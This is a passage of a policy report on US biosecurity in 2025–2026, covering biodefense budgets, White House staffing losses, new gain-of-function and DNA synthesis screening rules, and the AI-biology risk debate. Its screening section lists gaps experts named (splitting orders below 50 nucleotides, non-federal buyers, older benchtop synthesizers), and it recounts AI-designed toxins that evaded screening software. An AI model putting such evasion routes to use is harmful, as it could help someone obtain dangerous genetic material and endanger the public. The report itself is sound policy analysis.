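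The slight decline in 2025 is weak evidence of what Trump wanted. Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, under Biden, and Congress later extended the previous year's funding for research and development instead of writing a new budget. Spending was therefore likely to stay close to the 2024 level whoever was president. The administration's own requests, which included much larger cuts, are better evidence of its intentions.

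The totals can also hide changes inside an agency. NIAID had $6.5 billion in both 2025 and 2026, but it could spend far less of that on biodefense if it follows its new priorities. An analyst would have to review the individual grants to find out.

### Why spending held up better than White House staffing

Total biodefense spending declined only slightly in 2025, while the White House lost nearly all of its biosecurity staff. This is partly because a president can legally send borrowed staff back to their agencies within days, but needs Congress's approval for large, lasting changes to the budget of NIH or ASPR.

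The other reason is that coordinators cost little. At the cost per position that Biden requested for the White House pandemic office, 30 people would cost about $7 million a year, or roughly 0.03 percent of $20 billion. The White House could double such a team or dismiss all of it without noticeably changing total biodefense spending.

Spending figures are useful for judging how many vaccine doses the government can buy or how many laboratories it can support. They are much less useful for predicting whether the Agriculture Department and the CDC will agree on which farms to test. A count of White House staff is more useful for that, because enough good coordinators could settle the dispute, but it doesn't show whether the government has bought supplies such as masks.

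In July 2026, ASPR (2026) published an estimate that the health agencies would need $66.9 billion for medical countermeasures from fiscal year 2025 through 2029. Funding at the level proposed for 2026, which does not reflect the cuts proposed for 2027, would leave them $33.5 billion short.

The estimate is likely to be high because it comes from agencies that would receive the money. The gap is also based on the administration's proposal for 2026, and would presumably be smaller if based on the higher amounts Congress enacted. But an estimated need of more than $13 billion a year for countermeasures alone suggests that funding, though steady, was still well below what the government's own specialists considered adequate.

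The estimate does not settle what to buy first. For bird flu, NIH would support vaccine trials and research on treatments, ASPR would strengthen domestic vaccine manufacturing, and the CDC would watch for new viruses. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply chains at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the document lacked a cohesive plan of action. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, he argued that responsibility was too diffuse and coordination too weak for the government to set clear priorities, especially if Congress did not provide all the money. The director of the White House pandemic office is supposed to co-chair the group that coordinates these purchases, but Trump left the post empty until the month ASPR published its estimate.

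## Biosecurity rules that were revoked or delayed

The White House's biosecurity specialists also wrote rules on which experiments the government would pay for and how companies should check orders for synthetic DNA. In May 2025 Trump ordered replacements for the Biden administration's rules on both subjects. The new research policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months after the administration's own deadline, and the new rules on DNA orders followed in November, fifteen months late.

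### How synthesis screening works

Biologists often order synthetic DNA online from companies that make the requested sequence and ship it. Companies can now make pieces long enough for scientists to assemble into whole genes, or even the complete genomes of viruses and bacteria, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Someone with no access to a dangerous virus might therefore try to build it from mail-order pieces. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* gives this as the main reason for screening ("nucleic acid" covers both DNA and RNA).

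A careful company handles an order in three steps:

1. Software compares the sequence with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. The company checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible use for the DNA.
3. If something looks wrong, staff hold the order and ask questions. They may then fill it, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

A DNA order that matches a dangerous pathogen is often legitimate. A team developing an Ebola vaccine needs parts of Ebola's genetic code, but the same order from someone with no laboratory would be alarming. Screening rules set a minimum length because very short pieces of DNA can match many harmless organisms. The software may also miss unfamiliar harmful sequences.

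Laboratories can also buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on site. No outside company then sees what the laboratory makes unless the machine has built-in controls.

### The 2024 framework

The government first published guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, but following it was voluntary. Industry developed its own standards from the guidance, and HHS issued a revised version in 2023 that was also voluntary, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A voluntary system is weak because careful companies pay for checks that their competitors can skip.

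President Biden's October 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write screening rules, because AI might help people design or make dangerous biological agents. OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. Anyone who wanted federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

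Suppliers had to screen orders, report suspicious ones and protect their computer systems. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024), they only had to publish a statement that they complied, or give one to the customer and the funding agency. The framework did not require anyone outside the supplier to test whether its screening worked. Suppliers whose customers had no federal funding did not have to follow the rules.

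Scientists funded by agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense were due to start checking their suppliers on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

Trump had revoked the AI order on January 20, his first day back in office. The order had called for stronger biological safeguards, including the Homeland Security study of AI and weapons of mass destruction. But the revocation did not by itself repeal the DNA screening framework, which OSTP had issued separately. In May, Trump told OSTP to "revise or replace" the framework, which implies that it still existed.

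### The May 2025 order and its deadlines

Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, nine days after researchers had to start checking their suppliers and one day before another Biden-era policy was due to take effect. That policy combined oversight of research that others could misuse with oversight of experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

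In the order, the White House accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. A fact sheet issued with it, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called both the research policy and the screening framework inadequate because they "rely on self-reporting." The order paused some federally funded experiments and gave OSTP three deadlines:

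| What OSTP had to produce | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New rules on screening DNA orders | 90 days (August 3, 2025) | Issued November 5, 2026 |
| New policy on dangerous research | 120 days (September 2, 2025) | Approved July 20, 2026 |
| Strategy for research without federal funding | 180 days (November 1, 2025) | Still a subject for a working group to explore in July 2026 |

Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research Trump EO Tracker* describes the strategy as covering dangerous gain-of-function research and other high-risk work across the country. The strategy was probably the hardest of the three to produce, because the government can attach conditions to grants but not to research that companies fund themselves. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation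 welcomed the order's call for legislative proposals and urged OSTP to start talking to Congress before the 180 days were up.

### The AI Action Plan and the missed date

In July 2025, less than two weeks before the screening rules were due, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan was mostly about helping American companies develop AI faster, but it had a section on biosecurity. The White House warned there that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens" (quoted in Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

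The plan recommended that all institutions with federal science funding use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It called for the government to enforce this instead of trusting suppliers' own statements, and it proposed a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. By the summer of 2025, the administration had publicly chosen the main features of the policy it would issue in November 2026.

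August 3 passed without new rules. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) released a letter asking OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules on synthetic DNA. The same month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Executives of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by FAI, which helped organize the open letter.

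Some screening continued during the delay, because many of the larger companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common procedure for checking sequences and customers. But a smaller company deciding whether to buy screening software could not tell what the government would require, or when. Its customers did not know whether they would later have to switch suppliers.

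### What the July 2026 research policy restricts

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20. The White House released it on July 28, according to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, an article for a federation of American biology societies. The policy places federally funded research in four categories:

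| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after review by an independent board |
| Research in a "country of concern," or elsewhere abroad by an institution or person of concern | Banned |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the funding agency assesses the risk |

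An experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven results:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening a useful immune response or a vaccine's effect
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
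- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The first item includes mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Immune systems might not recognize them.

Before applying for funding, the lead researcher must declare in writing whether the work fits either definition. If it might, the researcher and a panel of at least five specialists at the same institution weigh its risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, the researcher and panel write a fuller assessment and a safety plan, which go to a single board serving the whole government. The board should make a recommendation within 90 days. Each year it may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers said their work was not risky.

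The duty to recognize and report dangerous gain-of-function research continues after a grant is awarded, because experiments can produce unexpected results. If the work starts to look like such research, the scientist must stop and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognize and report it can lose its current grants and up to five years of eligibility for new ones.

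The White House had criticized the Biden-era rules for relying on self-reporting. The new policy still begins with a scientist's own declaration, but audits and heavy penalties make a false declaration riskier. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must also report their privately funded gain-of-function work every year. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, although neglecting it may affect later applications for federal funding.

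### Computer models and laboratory work

The policy allows scientists to use AI to design new viruses, and to develop software that makes such designs, as long as the work stays on a computer and does not involve a country, institution or person of concern. If a scientist then proposes to make the virus with federal money, the ordinary rules on dangerous research apply. OSTP must also bring together officials from several agencies to follow developments that involve both AI and biology.

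There is a good reason to exempt computer work, since a computer file cannot infect anyone and the same software might help someone design a vaccine. But a dangerous design can spread far beyond the laboratory that made it, and people without federal grants could try to turn it into a real virus. They would probably need to buy synthetic DNA, so the exemption made DNA screening more important. The administration's screening rules did not come out until more than three months after the research policy.

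### The complaint that the policy is vague

Even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that the policy's wording would cause confusion, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The government, however, described the policy in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* as a "single, clear standard" replacing several complex and subjective ones.

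For example, a laboratory might grow a common bacterium with small amounts of an antibiotic to see how resistance develops. The experiment deliberately produces resistance to a useful drug, which is one of the seven results on the list. Whether the government may fund it depends on whether it "could result in significant negative societal consequences." University panels might disagree about how plausible that is for a bacterium already common in hospitals. Since a scientist can lose years of funding over a wrong answer, a cautious one may drop the experiment.

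The policy is simpler in the sense that it merges several sets of rules into one. The old rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, as Cobb explains. Scientists can immediately check whether a germ is on a list, but a list doesn't cover a new germ that is just as dangerous. A rule based on consequences can cover the new germ, but applying it requires more judgment calls. Published examples of permitted and banned experiments would remove much of the uncertainty.

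ASM, the professional society for microbiologists, objected mainly to the policy's breadth, warning that shutting down such broadly defined research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work. ASM has an interest in the outcome because it represents people who could lose grants. The policy explicitly permits the development of essential medicines and vaccines, but a vaccine developer may need to know which mutations would let a virus escape the vaccine, and studying those mutations is close to what the policy bans.

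The policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance, though Cobb gives the period as 120 days and CIDRAP expected the policy to take effect in mid-November. Projects that NIH suspended in June 2025 as possible gain-of-function research will remain suspended until the guidance and the review board are in place. If the agencies take the full 180 days, some scientists will have waited about a year and a half to learn whether they can resume.

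### The screening rules of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Like the 2024 framework, it applies to people and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding. The biggest change is that suppliers will now be checked. The comparison below draws on NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

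| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| How a supplier qualifies | It states that it follows the framework | It uses a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and meets other conditions |
| How a customer can tell | By finding or asking for the supplier's statement | By consulting a public list kept by HHS |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules covered their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screening service has not authorized, with limited offline exceptions |
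| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers and the screening services |

Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical units that make up DNA and RNA. They must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test whether screening services catch dangerous orders that it submits.

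Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for it for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A false statement could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control how their laboratories buy DNA, although Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that this will mean a lot of work for their biosafety officers.

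Specialists mostly saw the policy as an improvement. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, thought that moving from voluntary screening to verified screening was real progress, 王 reported, and Esvelt expected it to make misuse harder. But Esvelt and Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, pointed out several ways around it:

- Someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them together.
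- Buyers without federal funding are not covered.
- Older benchtop machines remain in use, and manufacturers do not have to buy them back or replace them.
- Scientists can alter a pathogen by methods that need no synthetic DNA.

The lack of private coverage may matter less in practice, because a supplier that sells to universities might find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems. Esvelt hoped that many would. But a company that sells only to private buyers still has little reason to pay for screening, and a person planning an attack would presumably look for such a company.

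The policy will take effect in stages over 340 days and will not be fully in force until October 2027. It depends heavily on NIST, which has to write standards and test the screening services in that time. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, and Endy doubted that the money was certain. Without it, the government could have too few people to run the verification system.

### No screening law yet

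Only Congress can extend these rules to the whole American market, and it had not done so by mid-November 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) found that the United States had no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, apart from a program covering certain dangerous agents and toxins.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would address the gap. NTI wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills then, because unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends.

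Political conditions are unusually favorable for a law requiring nucleic acid synthesis screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) found bipartisan interest on national security grounds, and industry support for putting screening requirements into law. Responsible companies have a commercial reason to want a law because their competitors would face the same costs. The paper also warned of gridlock in Congress and the risk that companies would gain too much influence over the rules.

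Until there is a law, another president can change the November policy as easily as Trump replaced the framework of 2024.

### Did staff losses cause the delays?

A former official told NOTUS that the deadlines were missed because the people working on the rules at the NSC and OSTP kept leaving. Another former official, who had recently worked on outbreak policy, told The Washington Post that the administration had "kneecapped themselves in their ability to create any policy" that would last.

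In the Post's article, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a White House official instead criticized the screening policy the administration had inherited, calling it inadequate and technically limited. The official said the administration had been developing policy for more than a year.

The White House had already criticized self-reporting on the day Trump signed the order, before the deadline passed, and the November policy did replace suppliers' statements with outside tests. Disagreement with Biden's policy explains why the administration wanted a new one, but not why the new one took eighteen months, because officials already knew what they disliked when they gave OSTP 90 days.

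Biden's larger team took six months to go from the AI order to the 2024 framework. That suggests Trump's 90-day deadline was too short for almost anyone, and that a delay of a few months would have been unremarkable. The comparison is rough, because Biden's team could build on guidance that HHS had just revised, and a system of outside testing is harder to design than one based on suppliers' statements. But the extra difficulty probably doesn't account for a whole additional year, especially since the November policy left the detailed standards for NIST to write later.

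Staff turnover could also explain the missed deadlines for the research policy and for privately funded research. The same small group, which included temporary and part-time staff, would have had to work on all three documents. But the administration did eventually finish two of them. Sara Brenner and Rachel Idowu took up their White House posts only in July 2026, so most of that month's research policy must have been drafted before they arrived. NTI, whose staff include former White House biosecurity officials, called the November screening system "workable," so a depleted staff could evidently produce a serious policy, though slowly.

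Dated drafts would be the best evidence of whether staff turnover or disagreement between departments caused more of the delay. If OSTP had no complete draft of the screening rules by early 2026, or if each new employee started over, turnover was probably the main cause. If a full draft was circulating in the fall of 2025 and the departments spent a year arguing over it, disagreement mattered more. Their written comments would show what they were arguing about, such as the cost to companies or how much power to give NIST. It would also help to know who was responsible for each document, when those people left, and how long their jobs stayed empty.

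Even if a long argument between departments held up the rules, the loss of White House staff might still be partly to blame, because settling such arguments was one of the main jobs of the people who had left.

The rules may also simply not have been a priority. In 2025 Trump's team concentrated on removing obstacles to AI development, and it became more interested in oversight only in the spring of 2026, according to the Post. A lack of interest in biosecurity could explain both the empty jobs and the missed deadlines, without one having caused the other. Turnover very probably slowed the work, but the published evidence does not show how much sooner a full staff would have finished it.

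## AI fears and the steps taken by August 2026

AI models became much better at biology while the White House was still working on its overdue rules for DNA orders. By August 2026 the administration and OpenAI had taken several steps on biological threats, some because of AI. But the appointments that put specialists back in the White House were a response to Ebola and other outbreaks.

### Why officials were worried

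Someone trying to make a biological weapon could use an AI chatbot for help with difficult laboratory work, or a specialized AI design program to help create a pathogen that current surveillance methods would not readily recognize. Scientists disagreed about how serious these risks were and how soon they might arise, according to the August 2026 Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

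Some of the evidence comes from AI companies, which test their own models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "high" if it would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm." In the summer of 2025, its researchers determined that its models were close to that level. OpenAI wrote the definition and ran the tests, so the finding was not independent. Still, apart from publicity, a company has little reason to exaggerate how useful its product would be to terrorists.

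In August 2026 the journal *Science* published a study in which researchers used AI to engineer new viruses designed to infect bacteria, not people. The study is good evidence that AI can help design a virus that works outside the computer. It is much weaker evidence about whether an amateur could do the same, or whether the method would work for a virus that has to survive the human immune system.

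In a test of the software that DNA companies use to check orders, Microsoft researchers used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that the software did not catch. In October 2025 they described how they had patched the gaps. The study showed that screening software can fall behind the design tools, and that its makers can improve it once someone finds the weakness. A design that gets past the software may not be dangerous, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may not be viable, and that someone has to make and test them to find out.

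The research organization RAND concluded that attackers have a significant advantage over defenders, because an attacker can try many times, while the authorities have to deal with every threat. This is true of terrorism generally, but a single biological attack could cause far more deaths than most bombs. The argument leaves out that attackers have to choose a design, obtain the materials, grow the agent and release it, and that they can fail or get caught at any stage.

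A RAND report from the same month, possibly the same report, proposed nine measures to make those stages harder. They include restricting access to the most dangerous biological data, disrupting the supply of materials and looking for signs of misuse, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026). The RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that AI was advancing quickly in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed."

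RAND also treated public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attacker has less to gain if doctors can contain an outbreak quickly. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report to which Beth Cameron contributed, uses a similar idea as its framework. If this reasoning is right, the staff who planned for ordinary pandemics were also part of the defense against AI-assisted attacks, even if they never worked on AI.

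The leading American AI companies block their models from answering questions about risky biological research and reserve more capable systems for trusted partners. Anthropic loosened its controls in August 2026 after researchers complained that they were too strict. Each company's controls cover only its own models, and OpenAI said in July that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download free, did not appear to have the same kinds of protection.

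### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on the other side is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

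This result should carry a lot of weight because the trial measured what people could do in a laboratory, not how well a model answered exam questions. A chatbot can describe a procedure perfectly and still barely help someone who has never kept cells alive. But a trial of this size could miss a small benefit, and it did not test people who already had laboratory training.

Trained people may be the more pressing concern, because someone who can already grow a virus has more use for a good suggestion from a chatbot than a novice does. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models. Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that one involved a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the company described these users as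 "working scientists" and did not claim they meant any harm. They may have been doing legitimate research from places where Anthropic does not offer its models.

The models in the trial were also more than a year old by August 2026, and their successors were much better at some kinds of biology. That month Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, Owens reported. The company did not make this ability generally available in its most capable model. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached a higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such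 tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

So the trial does not show how much a late 2026 model would help a novice. Repeating it with newer models would be the most useful way to find out. Progress in design does not automatically carry over to laboratory work, which still requires DNA, equipment and somewhere to grow the virus. Raj Panjabi, who had led the National Security Council's biological unit under Biden, wrote in October that AI had "not yet dissolved those barriers." But companies are trying to automate laboratories, and machines that run experiments could eventually replace some of the skill novices lack.

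Crystal Grant, a researcher at the Council on Strategic Risks, told the Post that "the ultimate fears are a ways out" and that the country had time to prepare. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, but how much time the country has is very uncertain.

### How hacking changed the administration's attitude

The administration became more interested in AI oversight in the spring of 2026 because a new generation of models had proved capable of hacking into computer networks. According to the Post, officials then accepted that the government should examine AI tools before their release, an idea they had earlier rejected.

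Anthropic's Mythos drew the most attention of any model. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles took part in meetings with Anthropic and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on how to respond to it, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

The change was uneven and incomplete. In May, newspapers reported that the White House was considering vetting AI models before release, perhaps by requiring government approval. The reports alarmed the technology industry, and administration officials gave conflicting accounts of their plans. A former Trump White House official complained to The Hill that there was "no clear direction or leader driving the agenda."

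The executive order that followed used a voluntary framework, an approach Wiles had reportedly favored. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then presented a plan for securing AI without new rules, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*. The administration had become much more willing to look at models in advance, but it did not give itself the power to approve or reject them.

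Officials may have found the risk of AI hacking more convincing than the biological risk because it is easier to demonstrate. A company can safely show a model breaking into a test network, but nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test with a pandemic virus. Evidence on the biological risk has to come from exams, experiments with harmless substitutes, and trials like the one with novices.

An AI model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, but a biological attack still needs someone to do physical work. Examining a model before release is therefore only one of several chances to stop a biological attack. A company could also refuse to sell the DNA, or a hospital could notice the first unusual cases. Those defenses depend on biologists and public health officials, whom the White House could not replace with cybersecurity specialists.

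Once officials accepted that AI models should be examined for their ability to hack, asking what else the models could do was a fairly small step. OpenAI said in August that the administration had "increasingly prioritized" biological risks as AI improved.

### The steps taken

OpenAI's contacts with the government about biology began in 2025, before the change of attitude. By the end of May 2026, it was also promoting a model for biological defense, according to Telecom Live's *OpenAI says it has briefed White House on new AI model*, which cited Axios. The table shows what had happened by mid-August 2026.

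| Date | Step | Source | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI briefed the administration and hosted more than 50 government experts | The Washington Post | OpenAI's tests of its own models |
| By the end of May 2026 | OpenAI briefed the White House and several agencies on its biodefense program | Telecom Live | The launch of the program |
| Early July 2026 | Sara Brenner took charge of the White House pandemic office | NOTUS, citing Bloomberg | Ebola and other outbreaks |
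| July 2026 | Rachel Idowu's return to the NSC became public | NOTUS | Probably Ebola |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI held more briefings on biological risks | The Washington Post, citing one anonymous person | AI's growing abilities in biology |
| August 2026 | Politico reported a new White House initiative | The Washington Post, citing Politico | Probably AI |
| Under way by August 2026 | The Pentagon was using AI to study antibodies | The Washington Post | Future pandemics and biological warfare |

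The table leaves out July's policy on dangerous research because it grew out of Trump's May 2025 order on gain-of-function experiments.

### OpenAI's briefings and its biodefense model

The 2025 summit took place in July at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, where participants discussed how the company's systems could help with biological defense.

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense Program would give "trusted developers" access to GPT-Rosalind, a model specialized for life sciences research and public health, according to Telecom Live. By August 2026, the company hoped to give government officials access to a version for biological defense. Such a tool could be valuable, especially if attackers have unrestricted models. But OpenAI was both warning the government about a risk and offering a product that might reduce it.

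The later briefings involved the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to one person familiar with the meetings. We don't know what OpenAI told the officials or what the officials did afterwards. The company's spokesperson said it welcomed the administration's partnership but gave no examples of decisions that had resulted. The Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

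Briefings are useful only if someone in the government can judge the information. The agencies still employed many biologists, and some probably attended, but the White House had far fewer people who could compare OpenAI's account with the intelligence agencies' view or ask another company whether its models had the same abilities.

### The initiative and the Pentagon's antibody work

Politico reported in August that the White House cyber office and a senior HHS official were taking part in the new initiative. The Post cited the report as one sign that officials were becoming more interested in AI's dangers, but it did not name the HHS official or describe the initiative's budget or tasks.

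A cybersecurity office was probably chosen to handle a biological problem because it had reportedly drafted much of the executive order on AI and was already involved in nearly every part of it, as Horizon Launchpad described. Its staff knew the AI companies and had the president's attention. The health official could supply some knowledge of biology, but one person could not do everything that the specialists who left in 2025 had done.

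At the Pentagon, a former health official who had led Operation Warp Speed was involved in using AI to develop defenses against future pandemics faster and to deter biological warfare. The work included analyzing billions of small changes to antibodies, the proteins that fight infection, to see how to respond to new forms of the coronavirus.

This treats AI mainly as a tool, which fits what Trump told foreign leaders at the United Nations in 2025: that he wanted to prevent biological weapons disasters and that AI could help. If the work succeeds, it could shorten the time between identifying a virus and having a treatment for it, whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. It would not help the White House decide which department should lead the response before a treatment is ready.

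### When the pandemic office reopened

Reports seem to differ on when the White House restaffed its pandemic office, OPPR. The Post wrote that the office "was resurrected as Ebola spread in Africa this spring." NOTUS, citing Bloomberg, reported that Brenner was appointed in early July.

The early July date is almost certainly right. The research organization KFF publishes *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a list it updates from public information. The June 9 version shows the OPPR director's post as vacant, and the November 10 version lists Brenner.

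The June list is not conclusive by itself, because it still named Marty Makary as FDA commissioner although he had resigned in May. But American Oversight described Brenner as "recently appointed" on July 16, which also fits early July. In the Post's sentence, "this spring" may describe when Ebola was spreading. If the reporters meant that the office reopened in the spring, they were probably wrong by a few weeks.

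### The appointments were about outbreaks

In a statement to NOTUS about Brenner's appointment, a White House spokesperson said she was on loan from HHS "to assist with the White House's response to the multiple ongoing outbreaks" and did not mention AI.

By July the United States had been through a record measles outbreak, a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship and thousands of illnesses from a parasite in lettuce. The largest emergency was Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where confirmed cases passed 1,100 and deaths passed 300 that summer, according to Cameron and Morrison in *America knows how to defeat Ebola*. After early delays, the Trump administration committed more than $700 million to the response and asked Congress for another $1.4 billion.

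Former health officials saw Idowu's return to the NSC the same way. She had been heavily involved in the response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic. One health official called her "truly the right person" and said she could do the work of two or three people. She might well have to do that much, since the job could range from sending medical teams to Congo to deciding what to do about an infected American.

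Brenner had a broader background. She is a preventive medicine physician who had been a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and had worked on COVID-19 data and tests under both Trump and Biden, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). She later became the FDA's second-ranking official, then moved to HHS in the spring of 2026 as a senior counselor to Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

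Brenner was also a controversial choice among vaccine supporters. CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* reported that she had written in a memo that there was no evidence COVID-19 vaccines benefited children. ("MAHA" is Kennedy's slogan, Make America Healthy Again.) A former official told NOTUS that the White House seemed to want someone it could trust at OPPR. Two former health officials nevertheless considered both Brenner and Idowu experienced and well placed to improve the response.

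An earlier Ebola outbreak was apparently not large enough to prompt the White House to appoint anyone to OPPR. Congo declared that outbreak in September 2025, with 38 confirmed cases and 31 deaths in its first weeks. A senior administration official said that Americans were working with Congolese health officials, but declined to tell NOTUS who at the White House was involved. John Lowe, who helps lead the network of American hospitals equipped for such diseases, said that agencies were talking to one another but without the usual structure and organization. The White House left OPPR empty for about nine more months.

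AI could have been a secondary reason for the 2026 appointments. OpenAI had been telling officials about biological risks since the previous summer, and Brenner's earlier White House job had covered biomedical technology. But the administration did not cite AI as a reason, and Idowu's experience was in fighting epidemics. If AI had been the main concern, the White House would more likely have hired someone who had worked on DNA screening or tested AI models.

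The appointments could still help with the response to an AI-assisted attack, because a deliberate outbreak would need many of the same responders as a natural one. They would help less with preventing an attack. OPPR had one person, down from 15 at its 2024 peak according to NOTUS, or 18 in January 2025 according to Time. A former health official said that Brenner and Idowu would have to be "very selective" about what they prioritized. Ebola was spreading, so they probably had little time for AI.

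### Staffing after August

The White House did add some people for Ebola. Cameron, who had led the NSC's biological unit under Obama and Biden, and J. Stephen Morrison wrote that "a few staff" had joined the NSC's Resilience Directorate to support the response, but did not say how many or how long they would stay. They thought the group fell far short of a directorate dedicated to biological threats and asked the administration to establish a permanent one. Cameron was obviously attached to the unit she once ran, but a temporary Ebola team leaves open who will deal with the next problem.

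There is little sign of a larger rebuilding after that. In September the Atlantic Council was still calling for more biodefense staff at the NSC. On November 10 KFF listed Brenner at OPPR but showed the post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant, as it had been in June. These lists cover only senior posts, so they would not show whether Brenner or Idowu had gained assistants.

Turnover continued at the health agencies. The lists show new leaders between June and November at the CDC, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and HHS's preparedness arm, ASPR. The CDC's Influenza Division had a director in June but not by November. Some of the new leaders may be excellent, but the White House's few coordinators had to get to know another group of officials.

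ASPR did seek outside advice. From October 22 to November 22, it took applications for the National Biodefense Science Board, a 13-member committee that advises the health secretary on outbreaks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The board also considers how new biotechnology could affect national security, according to ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026). Such a board can point out problems officials have missed, but it meets periodically and does not run the government's daily work.

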